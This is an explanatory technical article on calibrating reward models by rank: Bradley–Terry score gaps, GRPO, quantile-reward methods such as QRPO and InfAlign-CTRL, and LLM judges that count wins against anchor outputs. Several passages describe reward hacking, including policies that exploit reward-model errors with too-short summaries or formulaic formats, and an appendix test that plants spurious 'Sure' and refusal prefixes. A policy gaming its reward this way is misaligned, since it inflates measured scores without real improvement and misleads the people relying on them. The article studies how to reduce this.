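# Calibrating reward models by rank within a reference set of outputs

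## What does a reward model's score measure?

A reward model takes a prompt and a possible output, such as a question and an answer to it, and returns one number meant to measure how good the output is for that prompt. AI developers train reward models on judgements made by people or by other AI systems. They then use the scores to train a language model to produce higher-scoring outputs, or they sample N outputs from the language model and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N). When people make the judgements and the scores are used for training, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

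A reward model's score of 4.2 means little by itself, because the scale has no fixed zero and the zero point may differ for every prompt. A poem that scores 4.2 is therefore not necessarily better than a piece of code that scores 1.7. To address this, developers can sample a set of outputs for the same prompt, score them all, and rate a new output by how many of them it outscores. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the original score measured, which depends on how developers train reward models.

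### Training on pairs

A language model can produce many different outputs for any prompt, some more probable than others. Researchers who train such a model call it a policy, meaning its probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples, have it write two outputs for each prompt, and ask human labellers which they prefer. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with one extra layer on top that produces a single number.

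Labellers can also rank more than two outputs at once, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI split each ranking of K outputs into K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four yields six pairs (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*). Developers collect comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

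Getting numbers out of choices takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))

Here x is the prompt, y and y' are two outputs, r is the reward, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. During training, each labelled pair contributes a loss of −log σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser), and the optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

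### What the comparisons leave open

Since only differences enter the loss, part of the score is arbitrary. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone to the reward, so that r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x), changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, because c(x) cancels in the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. A reward model that gives two answers 3 and 2 fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives them 103 and 102, and the offset could be 100 for this prompt and −7 for the next. The labels don't determine the offset, so a trained network's offset for each prompt depends on its starting weights and on how it generalises.

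In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined five reward models by taking, for instance, the median or the lowest of their scores. If each model has its own offset for a prompt, the lowest score may simply come from the model with the lowest offset. They therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the scores for every prompt towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues mention that other researchers shift the rewards so that they average zero for each prompt.

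Such conventions make the scores unique but not comparable between prompts. If every prompt's average score is zero, an average answer to a question the language model handles very well gets the same score as an average answer to one it handles badly.

Comparing outputs to different prompts would tie the prompts' offsets together. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory doesn't require both outputs in a comparison to answer the same prompt. The paper recommends comparisons across prompts because, if rewards follow a normal distribution within each prompt, outputs to different prompts differ more on average, which makes the labels more accurate. However, the labeller may face odd questions, such as whether a limerick answers its prompt better than a proof answers another. Reward models trained on ratings of single outputs, such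 as toxicity labels, have no free offset, but most reward models for open-ended tasks are trained on comparisons within a prompt.

### What a gap means

One often reads that a reward model trained on comparisons learns only an order. The claim concerns the difference between ordinal information, which says only which of two things is better, and cardinal information, which also says by how much. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, a paper that proposes training on ranks alone, argue that Bradley–Terry training captures relative orderings rather than absolute reward scales. They are right that it fixes no absolute level. But a relative quantity can still have a size, and here it does. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap gives

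r(x,y) − r(x,y') = log( P / (1 − P) )

where P is the probability that a rater prefers y. The gap is the log-odds of the preference. A gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of about 73%.

The training loss depends on the size of the gap between two scores as well as on their order. Suppose 100 raters compare two outputs and 73 choose the first. The third column below gives the average loss for several gaps the reward model might assign, and the last column gives the average loss if all 100 choose the first.

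| Gap | Predicted preference | Loss if 73 of 100 agree | Loss if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.609 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.583 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.667 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.098 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.160 | 0.0003 |

Any positive gap between the scores puts the two outputs in the right order, but with 73 votes the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1 and rises steeply beyond it. The minority's votes provide the cardinal information because they raise the loss when the gap becomes too wide.

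If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) restate this result in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Pukdee and colleagues show that when preferences do not follow the model, training settles on the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, with more weight on pairs that the dataset compares more often. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The gap between two scores in such a model is a compromise among many comparisons and may be wrong for any particular pair.

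*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares the logistic curve with how often people preferred the higher-scoring output of a pair at different score gaps. Reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness followed the curve very well. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning they ordered pairs correctly a little more often than their score gaps implied. So the size of a score gap can be informative, at least for outputs like those in the training data.

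The gap between two outputs' scores measures how widely people agree on which is better, not how much better they think it is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first output, and under that definition a gap of 1 means that 73% of people would choose it. Correcting one typo in an essay could win almost every vote and produce a large gap, while a far more consequential change that splits opinion 60 to 40 produces a gap of only 0.4.

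### When the gap has no limit

With unanimous votes, the loss in the last column of the table keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, so the best fit is an infinite difference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues stress how easily this happens with few labels. If 80% of people would prefer one output and a developer asks three people, all three will choose it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If the developer asks only one person, the vote is always unanimous.

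Real reward models still return finite scores, because a single network has to fit many pairs at once and developers regularise it or stop its training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard the resulting underfit as useful because it keeps the scores moderate. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats it as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models that predicted probabilities drift towards 1, and adds a term to the loss to restrain how much the score gaps grow. The order of two outputs is therefore much more reliable than the gap between their scores. Where labels are nearly unanimous, the difference between a gap of 4 and a gap of 8 may reflect the length of training or the strength of the regulariser more than the raters' choices.

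### From scores to training

What happens to these gaps when developers train a policy on them? The standard objective is to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the one training starts from. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost with weight β for moving the policy's distribution of outputs away from the reference policy's. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the outputs. The optimum has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the basis of their method:

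π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. An offset c(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and drops out, so two reward models that differ only by offsets lead to the same optimal policy.

The gaps between scores affect the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference policy's odds between two outputs by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, a gap of 4 by about 3,000 and a gap of 8 by nearly 9 million. A distinction that the labels barely support can therefore change the policy a great deal. When a handful of labels happen to agree, the fitted gap can grow toward infinity, which drives the worse output's probability to zero however large β is, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference on that pair.

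Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that rescales rewards before using them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method and sampled a group of 64 outputs for each prompt in its experiments. The reward model scores every output in the group, and GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is the signed weight that a training step gives to an output. The step makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For example, four outputs with rewards of 5, 4, 3 and 0 get advantages of about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60.

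Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's offset, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that this suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between outputs to the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the unit. Rewards of 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0 produce the same four advantages as before, although under the Bradley–Terry model the widest of these gaps corresponds to a preference of only about 51%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, for questions with right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. One correct answer among 64 gets an advantage of about 8, against 1 when half are correct. GRPO keeps the relative spacing within the group, including the distance of an outlier from the rest.

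Any of these methods can also push the policy toward outputs that are scored wrongly. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest score to different outputs, out of 16, more than half the time on both the summarisation and the dialogue task, and they differed more often as a policy trained against one of them. The models also shared some errors. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. The models differed in the order of outputs as well as the distances between scores, so discarding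 the distances cannot prevent reward hacking by itself.

Researchers often judge a trained policy by its win rate, the probability that its output is preferred to another policy's output on the same prompt, rather than by the size of its rewards. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a single output. It defines an output's quantile reward as the probability that the output beats a fresh one from the reference policy. The average quantile reward over a policy's outputs is that policy's win rate against the reference. An output that beats 80 of 100 sampled alternatives has a quantile reward of 0.8, whether its raw score is 4.2 or 104.2 and regardless of the margin by which it wins.

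## What does a policy trained on ranks learn?

A developer who replaces the reward model's score with the quantile reward can keep the rest of the training objective, including the KL penalty. Let u be an output's quantile reward, the share of reference outputs that it beats. The optimal policy has the same form as for any other reward:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(u/β) / Z

Each output's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a factor that depends only on the output's rank. With raw scores, the constant Z differs between prompts and has no general formula. With ranks, Z is the same for every prompt. A tenth of the reference policy's outputs fall in the bottom tenth of its own ranking, another tenth in the next, and so on, so u spreads evenly between 0 and 1 as long as outputs don't tie. This holds for any prompt, reward model and reference policy. Since Z is the average of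 exp(u/β) over the reference policy's outputs,

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

### The optimal policy at β = 0.1

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The table below shows how much the optimal policy raises or lowers the probability of outputs at different ranks. The last column shows the same for best-of-9 sampling from the reference policy.

| Quantile reward u | Factor with quantile rewards, β = 0.1 | Factor with best-of-9 |
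|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.77 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

With β = 0.1, training makes only the top 23% of the reference policy's outputs more likely. The trained policy's win rate against the reference policy equals its average quantile reward, which is 1/(1 − exp(−1/β)) − β, or 0.90. The KL divergence is about 1.30 nats. For small β, the win rate is close to 1 − β and the KL divergence is close to log(1/β) − 1.

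No output becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as under the reference policy, here ten times, however high its raw score. If the reward model wrongly favours a kind of output that makes up 1% of what the reference policy writes, the optimal policy will produce it at most about 10% of the time. Training on raw scores has no such limit, because a large enough gap in scores can outweigh any reference probability. The limit also applies to outputs that really are exceptional, and it loosens as β falls. At β = 0.001, an output can become a thousand times as likely.

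### Why the result resembles best-of-N

Best-of-N keeps an output of rank u only if the other N − 1 samples rank lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the one kept, so best-of-N multiplies the output's reference probability by N·u^(N−1). Its win rate is N/(N+1) and its KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. For N = 9 these are 0.90 and 1.31 nats, almost the same as for quantile rewards at β = 0.1. Best-of-9 is very slightly worse because the policy trained on u has the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence.

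Using log u as the reward reproduces best-of-N exactly. Then exp(log u/β) = u^(1/β), and dividing by β/(1+β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting N − 1 = 1/β gives N·u^(N−1) again. For example, β = 1/8 gives best-of-9.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, interpret the optimal policy for u itself as approximately best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1 this gives best-of-11, whose win rate of 0.917 is slightly higher than the optimal policy's, but the approximation improves as β shrinks. They also prove that if two smooth, increasing functions of u have finite values and the same positive slope at u = 1, training on either leads to the same policy as β approaches zero. With a small β only the highest ranks matter, and over such a narrow range any smooth curve is nearly a straight line.

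Optimising win rates is an older idea than these methods. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023. IPO maximises the average probability that people prefer the policy's output to a reference output, minus a KL penalty, and it learns from pairs of outputs without calculating ranks. Balashankar and colleagues treat this objective as the same as training on the quantile reward. The two differ in one way when the ranks come from a reward model's scores. If 51% of people prefer an output to each reference output, it is worth 0.51 under IPO, but its quantile reward is 1 because it outscores all the references.

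Several methods from 2024, including BonBon, BOND and variational best-of-N, train a policy so that a single sample resembles the best of N. This is called best-of-N distillation, and it avoids generating N outputs for every request. Matrenok and colleagues note that BOND and variational best-of-N had already identified log u as the reward that produces the best-of-N policy. ReST (2023) also experimented with ranks by fine-tuning on outputs whose quantile reward passed a threshold.

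### Training on one output at a time

Knowing Z makes a simpler kind of training possible. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = u − β log Z

The developer can calculate the right-hand side for any single output. It determines how much more or less likely that output is under the optimal policy than under the reference policy, so the developer can train the policy by ordinary regression towards this value.

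Developers who don't have Z but want to fit the optimal policy directly usually work with pairs of outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, uses the difference in reward between two outputs for the same prompt, so Z cancels. That difference determines only how the two outputs' probabilities change relative to each other. Both can fall during training as long as the worse output's falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to other outputs, which may not appear in the data.

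Z is hard to estimate for raw scores because it is the average of exp(r/β) over reference outputs, and rare high rewards dominate that average. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1. The outputs that contribute most to Z then have rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, and a developer would expect to draw around 10^23 outputs before finding one. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take exp(100) samples per prompt. They give this as about 10^40, but it is closer to 10^43.

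That comparison makes raw scores look worse than it should, because the same β lets the policy change much more with raw scores than with quantile rewards. With these normally distributed raw scores, β = 0.1 puts the optimal policy 50 nats from the reference policy, compared with 1.3 nats for quantile rewards. To limit the distance to 1.3 nats with raw scores, a developer would set β to about 0.62 standard deviations. The paper's formula then gives a standard error of about 0.35 for an estimate of log Z from 100 samples.

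Quantile rewards have sampling error too. With n reference outputs, the standard error of u is √(u(1−u)/n). At u = 0.9 and n = 100, this is 0.03, or 0.3 after dividing by β = 0.1. So for a modest amount of training on normally distributed rewards, the two approaches are about equally noisy. Ranks still have the advantage that a long tail of high rewards doesn't make them noisier, and that one value of β means the same thing across prompts and reward models.

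### How QRPO works

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) turns the equation above into a training method:

1. For each prompt, sample n outputs from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Score each training output and calculate u as the share of reference outputs that score no higher than it does.
3. Adjust the policy to minimise the squared difference between β · log(π/π_ref) and u − β log Z.

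The training outputs can come from the reference policy, another model or people. The developer can do all the sampling and scoring before training starts, whereas GRPO samples from the current policy throughout training.

At β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77. An output that beats all the references has a target of 0.23, which means it becomes ten times as likely. Any output below u = 0.77 has a negative target and becomes less likely. With β = 0.01, only the top 5% of reference outputs have positive targets, and with β = 0.001, only about the top 1% do.

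At small β, training mostly lowers the probability of the outputs it uses. Matrenok and colleagues tested this on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, whose quantile rewards averaged about 0.91 and 0.45 respectively. At β = 0.1, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but at β ≤ 0.01 both became less likely. The policy could still improve, because lowering the probability of bad outputs more than that of good ones can generalise to raising the probability of even better ones. But in some of these runs the policy improved rapidly and then degraded sharply, and the researchers consider such a small β unsuitable for training a model on many tasks at once.

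They suggest running several rounds at a larger β instead, with the latest policy becoming the reference policy each time. If the reward stays the same, N rounds at β lead to the same optimum as one round at β/N. But ranks change when the reference policy changes. Two rounds of best-of-9, where the second ranks outputs against the first round's policy, are equivalent to best-of-81. The resulting policy has a win rate of 0.988 against the original reference, while a single round on quantile rewards at β = 0.05 reaches 0.95. Re-ranking therefore moves the policy further than the β/N rule implies.

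### What QRPO achieved

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs: DPO; REBEL, which fits differences between raw rewards; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for output length. They trained 225 models per method. In the chat experiments, they started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, used two datasets of prompts and answers (Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback), and took rewards from the ArmoRM reward model.

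The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The win rates are percentages, statistically corrected for answer length.

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
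| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every row, though it never led SimPO by more than 2.8 points. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat each training run, so their error bars cover variation in evaluation but not variation between training runs. Without the correction for length, DPO beat QRPO in both Mistral experiments.

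On LeetCode programming problems, the reward was the share of test cases a solution passed. QRPO raised the average from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is larger than the error bars of 1.0 and 1.4 points, but it comes from only about 110 test problems and one training run per setting.

QRPO gives each output its own target, so it doesn't need paired outputs. The paper presents this as learning from "absolute" rewards, but training uses only the rewards' quantiles, which discards their magnitudes. Two solutions that pass 40% and 60% of the tests get the same quantile reward if no reference solution falls between them. QRPO also counts a tie as a win. If every reference solution to a hard problem fails all its tests, a new solution that also fails them all gets a quantile reward of 1, and training makes it more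 likely.

The chat experiments are also weak evidence for fine-grained ranking. They used one reference output per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference output, u can only be 0 or 1, so QRPO trains only on whether the training output beat a single sample. The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, for which the theoretical optimum is roughly best-of-3,300. One reference output can't distinguish an output in the top half from one in the top thousandth. At that β, a losing output also has about 400 times as much weight as a winning one at the start of training, so these runs mostly tested a method for suppressing losing outputs.

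A separate experiment varied the number of reference outputs. More reference outputs steadily improved the result when the training outputs came from the reference policy itself. With training outputs from a stronger model, one or three reference outputs were nearly enough, since most of the training outputs ranked near the top. The benefit of a precise rank thus depends on how much the training data overlap with the reference policy's outputs. Ranks also cluster near the top if a policy improves until it beats nearly every reference output. The researchers acknowledge this problem and propose updating the reference policy when it happens.

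They also looked for length bias, a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. For each method's best Llama model on Magpie-Air, they compared an answer's length with how much training had raised its probability. DPO and SimPO favoured longer answers, while QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. ArmoRM's training had included a correction for length, and the researchers conjecture that DPO and SimPO lose this correction when they reduce scores to preferences. But on Magpie-Air QRPO also reduced each score to a win or a loss against its single reference output, so losing detail can't be the whole explanation. The lack of a trend also isn't specific to ranks, since REBEL uses magnitudes.

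QRPO did not always produce short answers either. After training on UltraFeedback, the Llama model's win rate was 65.6% before correction for length and 49.8% after, which suggests that much of its uncorrected advantage came from longer answers.

### Training for best-of-N use

So far the aim has been to make a single output as good as possible. But a developer may plan to sample N outputs from the trained policy and show the user only the best one. It then matters little how bad the other outputs are. Balashankar and colleagues designed InfAlign-CTRL for this situation. The method has three steps:

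1. Calibrate: estimate u from reference outputs for each prompt (100 in their experiments), counting a tie as half a win.
2. Transform: apply a function Φ to u, chosen for the way in which people will use the policy.
3. Train: maximise the average of Φ(u) minus the KL penalty, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

They measure success by the inference-time win rate, which for best-of-N is the probability that the best of N outputs from the trained policy beats the best of N from the reference policy. The ideal Φ for this purpose has the slope

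Φ'(u) = N² · F(u)^(N−1) · u^(N−1)

where F(u) is the share of the trained policy's own outputs that rank below u. A small improvement at rank u changes the result only if the output is the best of the policy's N samples and the reference policy's best sample has almost the same rank. The F(u) term accounts for the first condition and the u term for the second. With N = 1 the slope is constant, so the ideal reward is u itself.

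The trained policy depends on Φ and Φ depends on the trained policy, so the researchers solve for both by iteration. They don't need a language model to do this. Because u has the same even spread for every reference policy and reward model, the relationship between win rate and KL divergence is also the same, and a simulation with numbers between 0 and 1 is enough to find Φ. (The proof assumes that no outputs tie.)

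For best-of-4, the simple function exp(10u) performs almost as well as the ideal. Under this function, moving from the 90th percentile to the top is worth about 8,000 times as much as moving from the bottom to the 10th percentile. For best-of-2, exp(5u) is almost ideal.

The same reasoning works for worst-of-N, where only the lowest-ranked of N outputs counts. This models an attacker who asks a chatbot the same harmful question repeatedly and keeps the least safe answer. For N = 4, −exp(−10u) is close to ideal. It reverses the emphasis, so nearly all the reward comes from avoiding the worst outputs. Ranks alone don't determine what a policy learns, because a developer still has to decide how much each step in rank is worth. The identity function makes every step count equally, and other choices of Φ make the steps unequal again. These differences in step size reflect the intended use rather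 than how strongly the raters preferred one output.

Balashankar and colleagues tested InfAlign-CTRL on Google's PaLM-2 models against methods including IPO, BonBon, BOND and training on raw scores. With the transformation for best-of-4, its inference-time win rate was higher than the best competing method's by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation. The worst-of-4 version gained up to 5% on harmlessness. With u as the reward and only one output sampled, InfAlign-CTRL did better than the alternatives on helpfulness and harmlessness and about as well on summarisation. Calibration took about 29% of the total training time.

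The functions that did best in the simulation also did best in the experiments, which supports the theory. However, a larger PaLM-2 reward model judged all the outputs, and it agreed with human preferences only 76–78% of the time on these tasks, though the researchers note that human raters often agree with each other no more than that. The gains are also the largest improvements over the best rival, as measured by a reward model, and people might not notice the smaller ones.

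In an appendix, they report that calibration also reduces reward hacking. They added "Sure" to the start of the preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, and a refusal to the start of those in the harmlessness data. A reward model trained on these data could learn to reward the added phrase instead of the content. When they tested on pairs in which the worse response contained the phrase, calibrated reward models picked the better response more often than uncalibrated ones.

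This is hard to reconcile with Balashankar and colleagues' own proof that calibration preserves the order of outputs for a prompt. If a reward model gives the worse response a higher score, that response will still rank at least as high after calibration, because it beats every reference output that the better response beats. Calibration alone can create ties but cannot correct a wrong choice. Something else must therefore have differed between the two kinds of reward model, and they don't say what. The test also measures only the accuracy of reward models, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on ranks exploits their errors less.

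## Can a judge rank outputs by comparing them with anchors?

QRPO and InfAlign-CTRL obtain ranks from a reward model's scores. Developers can instead ask an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates outputs in words, to compare a new output with each of several stored outputs for the same prompt, called anchors. The share of anchors that the new output beats can serve as its rank.

Some developers prompt an existing language model to act as the judge. Others train one on human preferences, and researchers call the result a generative reward model. It can write out its reasoning about both outputs before picking the better one, whereas a conventional reward model only returns a single number.

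### Why the judge's probabilities make poor scores

GRPO requires a numerical reward for each output, but a judge picks the better of two outputs. The usual workaround is to have the policy generate one comparison output by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. The judge compares each new output with this one, and the reward is the probability the judge assigns to the token naming the new output as the winner.

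Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RRC* by training a conventional reward model and a generative one from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on the same 40,500 human preferences. The generative model was much better at picking the better of two outputs on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But policies trained with the two models scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2, with 31.4% for the generative model and 30.5% for the conventional one. Only the generative model was also trained on the labellers' written reasons. This may explain some of its lead in picking the better output, but not why most of that lead disappeared when the model supplied rewards.

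The researchers think the written reasoning settles the verdict before the judge names the winner, so the probability of the final token is close to 0 or 1. In a related model that they trained to grade single outputs, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. When probabilities are this extreme, a narrow win gets nearly the same reward as an easy one. Leaving out the reasoning raised the AlpacaEval 2 result only slightly, to 32.4%.

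### Counting wins instead

Wang and colleagues count verdicts and ignore the probabilities. In one version of their method, the judge compares every pair of outputs in the group that GRPO samples, and each output's reward is proportional to its number of wins. These verdicts can form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method can also make the order consistent before it assigns rewards.

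In the other version, a fixed reference policy writes n anchors for each prompt before training starts. The judge compares every new output y with every anchor, and the reward is

r(x,y) = α · (number of anchors that y beats)

with α = 0.1. Dividing this reward by αn gives the share of anchors that y beats. Since the anchors are samples from the reference policy, this share is an estimate of y's quantile reward. The constant αn makes no difference to GRPO, which standardises rewards within the group, except in runs that add a separate reward for correct formatting.

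A judge that samples its reasoning may reach different verdicts on the same pair. Suppose it prefers an output to each anchor 60% of the time. With one verdict per anchor, the output beats 60% of the anchors on average, which is its value under IPO. A quantile reward calculated from scores would be 1.

Majority voting moves the estimate from the first value towards the second. With eight verdicts per anchor, a 60% preference wins the comparison about 83% of the time. Eight votes can tie, and the anchor version counts a tie as a win for the new output, so an output that the judge can't tell apart from an anchor beats it 64% of the time. Voting reduces random variation but not consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, which affects all eight votes. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the two outputs to counter judges' tendency to favour one position.

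### What counting wins achieved

The main experiments used eight outputs per prompt and eight anchors. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before it answers, with reward models of the same size. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
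| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probabilities | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins over every other output | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| The same, with eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Wins over eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| The same, with eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Anchors account for 3.6 points of the rise from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Voting adds the other 1.9 points but takes eight times as many judgements. But for a policy that answers without reasoning, voting lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result with anchors from 35.2% to 34.8%.

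OpenAI models judged the AlpacaEval 2 outputs, so the policy can't have gained there merely by learning the preferences of the judge that trained it. The gain on MATH-500 is also reassuring because its problems have right and wrong answers. However, the researchers chose the checkpoint to report from each run by applying AlpacaEval 2's procedure to 500 other prompts, which tends to raise every method's score on that benchmark.

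Extra judge calls aren't the main reason for the ranking methods' gains. With the smaller reward models, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls as the ranking methods. It reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 35.8% for anchors and 36.4% for all pairs. Some of the gain may come from the variety of comparisons, because the probability method compares each output with a single greedy output, while the ranking methods compare it with seven or eight different ones. Averaging the judge's probabilities over eight different anchors would have separated the effect of this variety from the effect of ranking.

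The researchers also varied the number of anchors. Eight or 16 were enough for substantial gains, further anchors added less and less, and at 256 performance levelled off or fell slightly. Sampling error explains most of this pattern. For an output that beats half the reference policy's outputs, the standard error of the estimated quantile reward is 0.18 with eight anchors, 0.13 with 16 and 0.03 with 256. More anchors don't correct the judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues suspect that very large sets contain many similar anchors. That could explain why the gains stopped, but it is unlikely to explain why performance fell, since a redundant anchor mostly repeats a verdict the judge has already given. The small fall may be due to chance.

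### How many comparisons does a ranking need?

Comparing every pair of m outputs takes m(m−1)/2 comparisons, and comparing each output with n anchors takes mn. Anchors therefore need fewer comparisons only if n is less than (m−1)/2.

| Outputs per prompt | All pairs | 4 anchors | 8 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 32 | 64 |
| 16 | 120 | 64 | 128 |
| 32 | 496 | 128 | 256 |

Wang and colleagues present anchors as requiring less computation than comparing all pairs. They say the computation for all pairs of m outputs grows like m log m, although their formula is quadratic. In their main experiments, with eight outputs and eight anchors, the anchor version needed 64 comparisons per prompt and the all-pairs version needed only 28. Training with anchors was still faster, at 10.6 hours against 13.2, so the speedup can't come from making fewer comparisons.

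Sports tournaments suggest ways to rank a group with fewer comparisons. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares five schemes for training a travel-planning agent that uses search and navigation tools. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, compares two attempts at the same task, including their reasoning and tool calls, once in each order. The table shows how often the agent's plans beat a set of baseline plans after training with eight attempts per prompt. Before this training, the agent won 16.4% of the time.

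| Ranking scheme | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (winners meet winners) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | about 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The single anchor is a greedy output from the current policy. Wins and losses against one anchor could only divide the group in two, so the scheme ranks the other attempts by the numerical scores the judge gives in each comparison. This scheme still did worst. When two attempts both beat the anchor easily or both lose badly, comparing them with a single anchor is little help in deciding which is better.

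Seeded single elimination uses those same comparisons as a preliminary round. It then pairs the strongest attempt with the weakest, the second strongest with the second weakest, and so on, so that good attempts don't meet early. The final rank depends mainly on how far each attempt gets, and the rewards are evenly spaced from 1 for the winner to 0 for the last. This method scored within half a point of comparing all pairs, with half as many comparisons.

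With 16 attempts per prompt, the agent's win rate rose to 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO using the judge's scores for single outputs. That gap overstates the benefit of ranking, because the judge received only the final answers when it scored outputs for GRPO but received the reasoning and tool calls when it compared them. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges in the final evaluation. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic judgements agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time.

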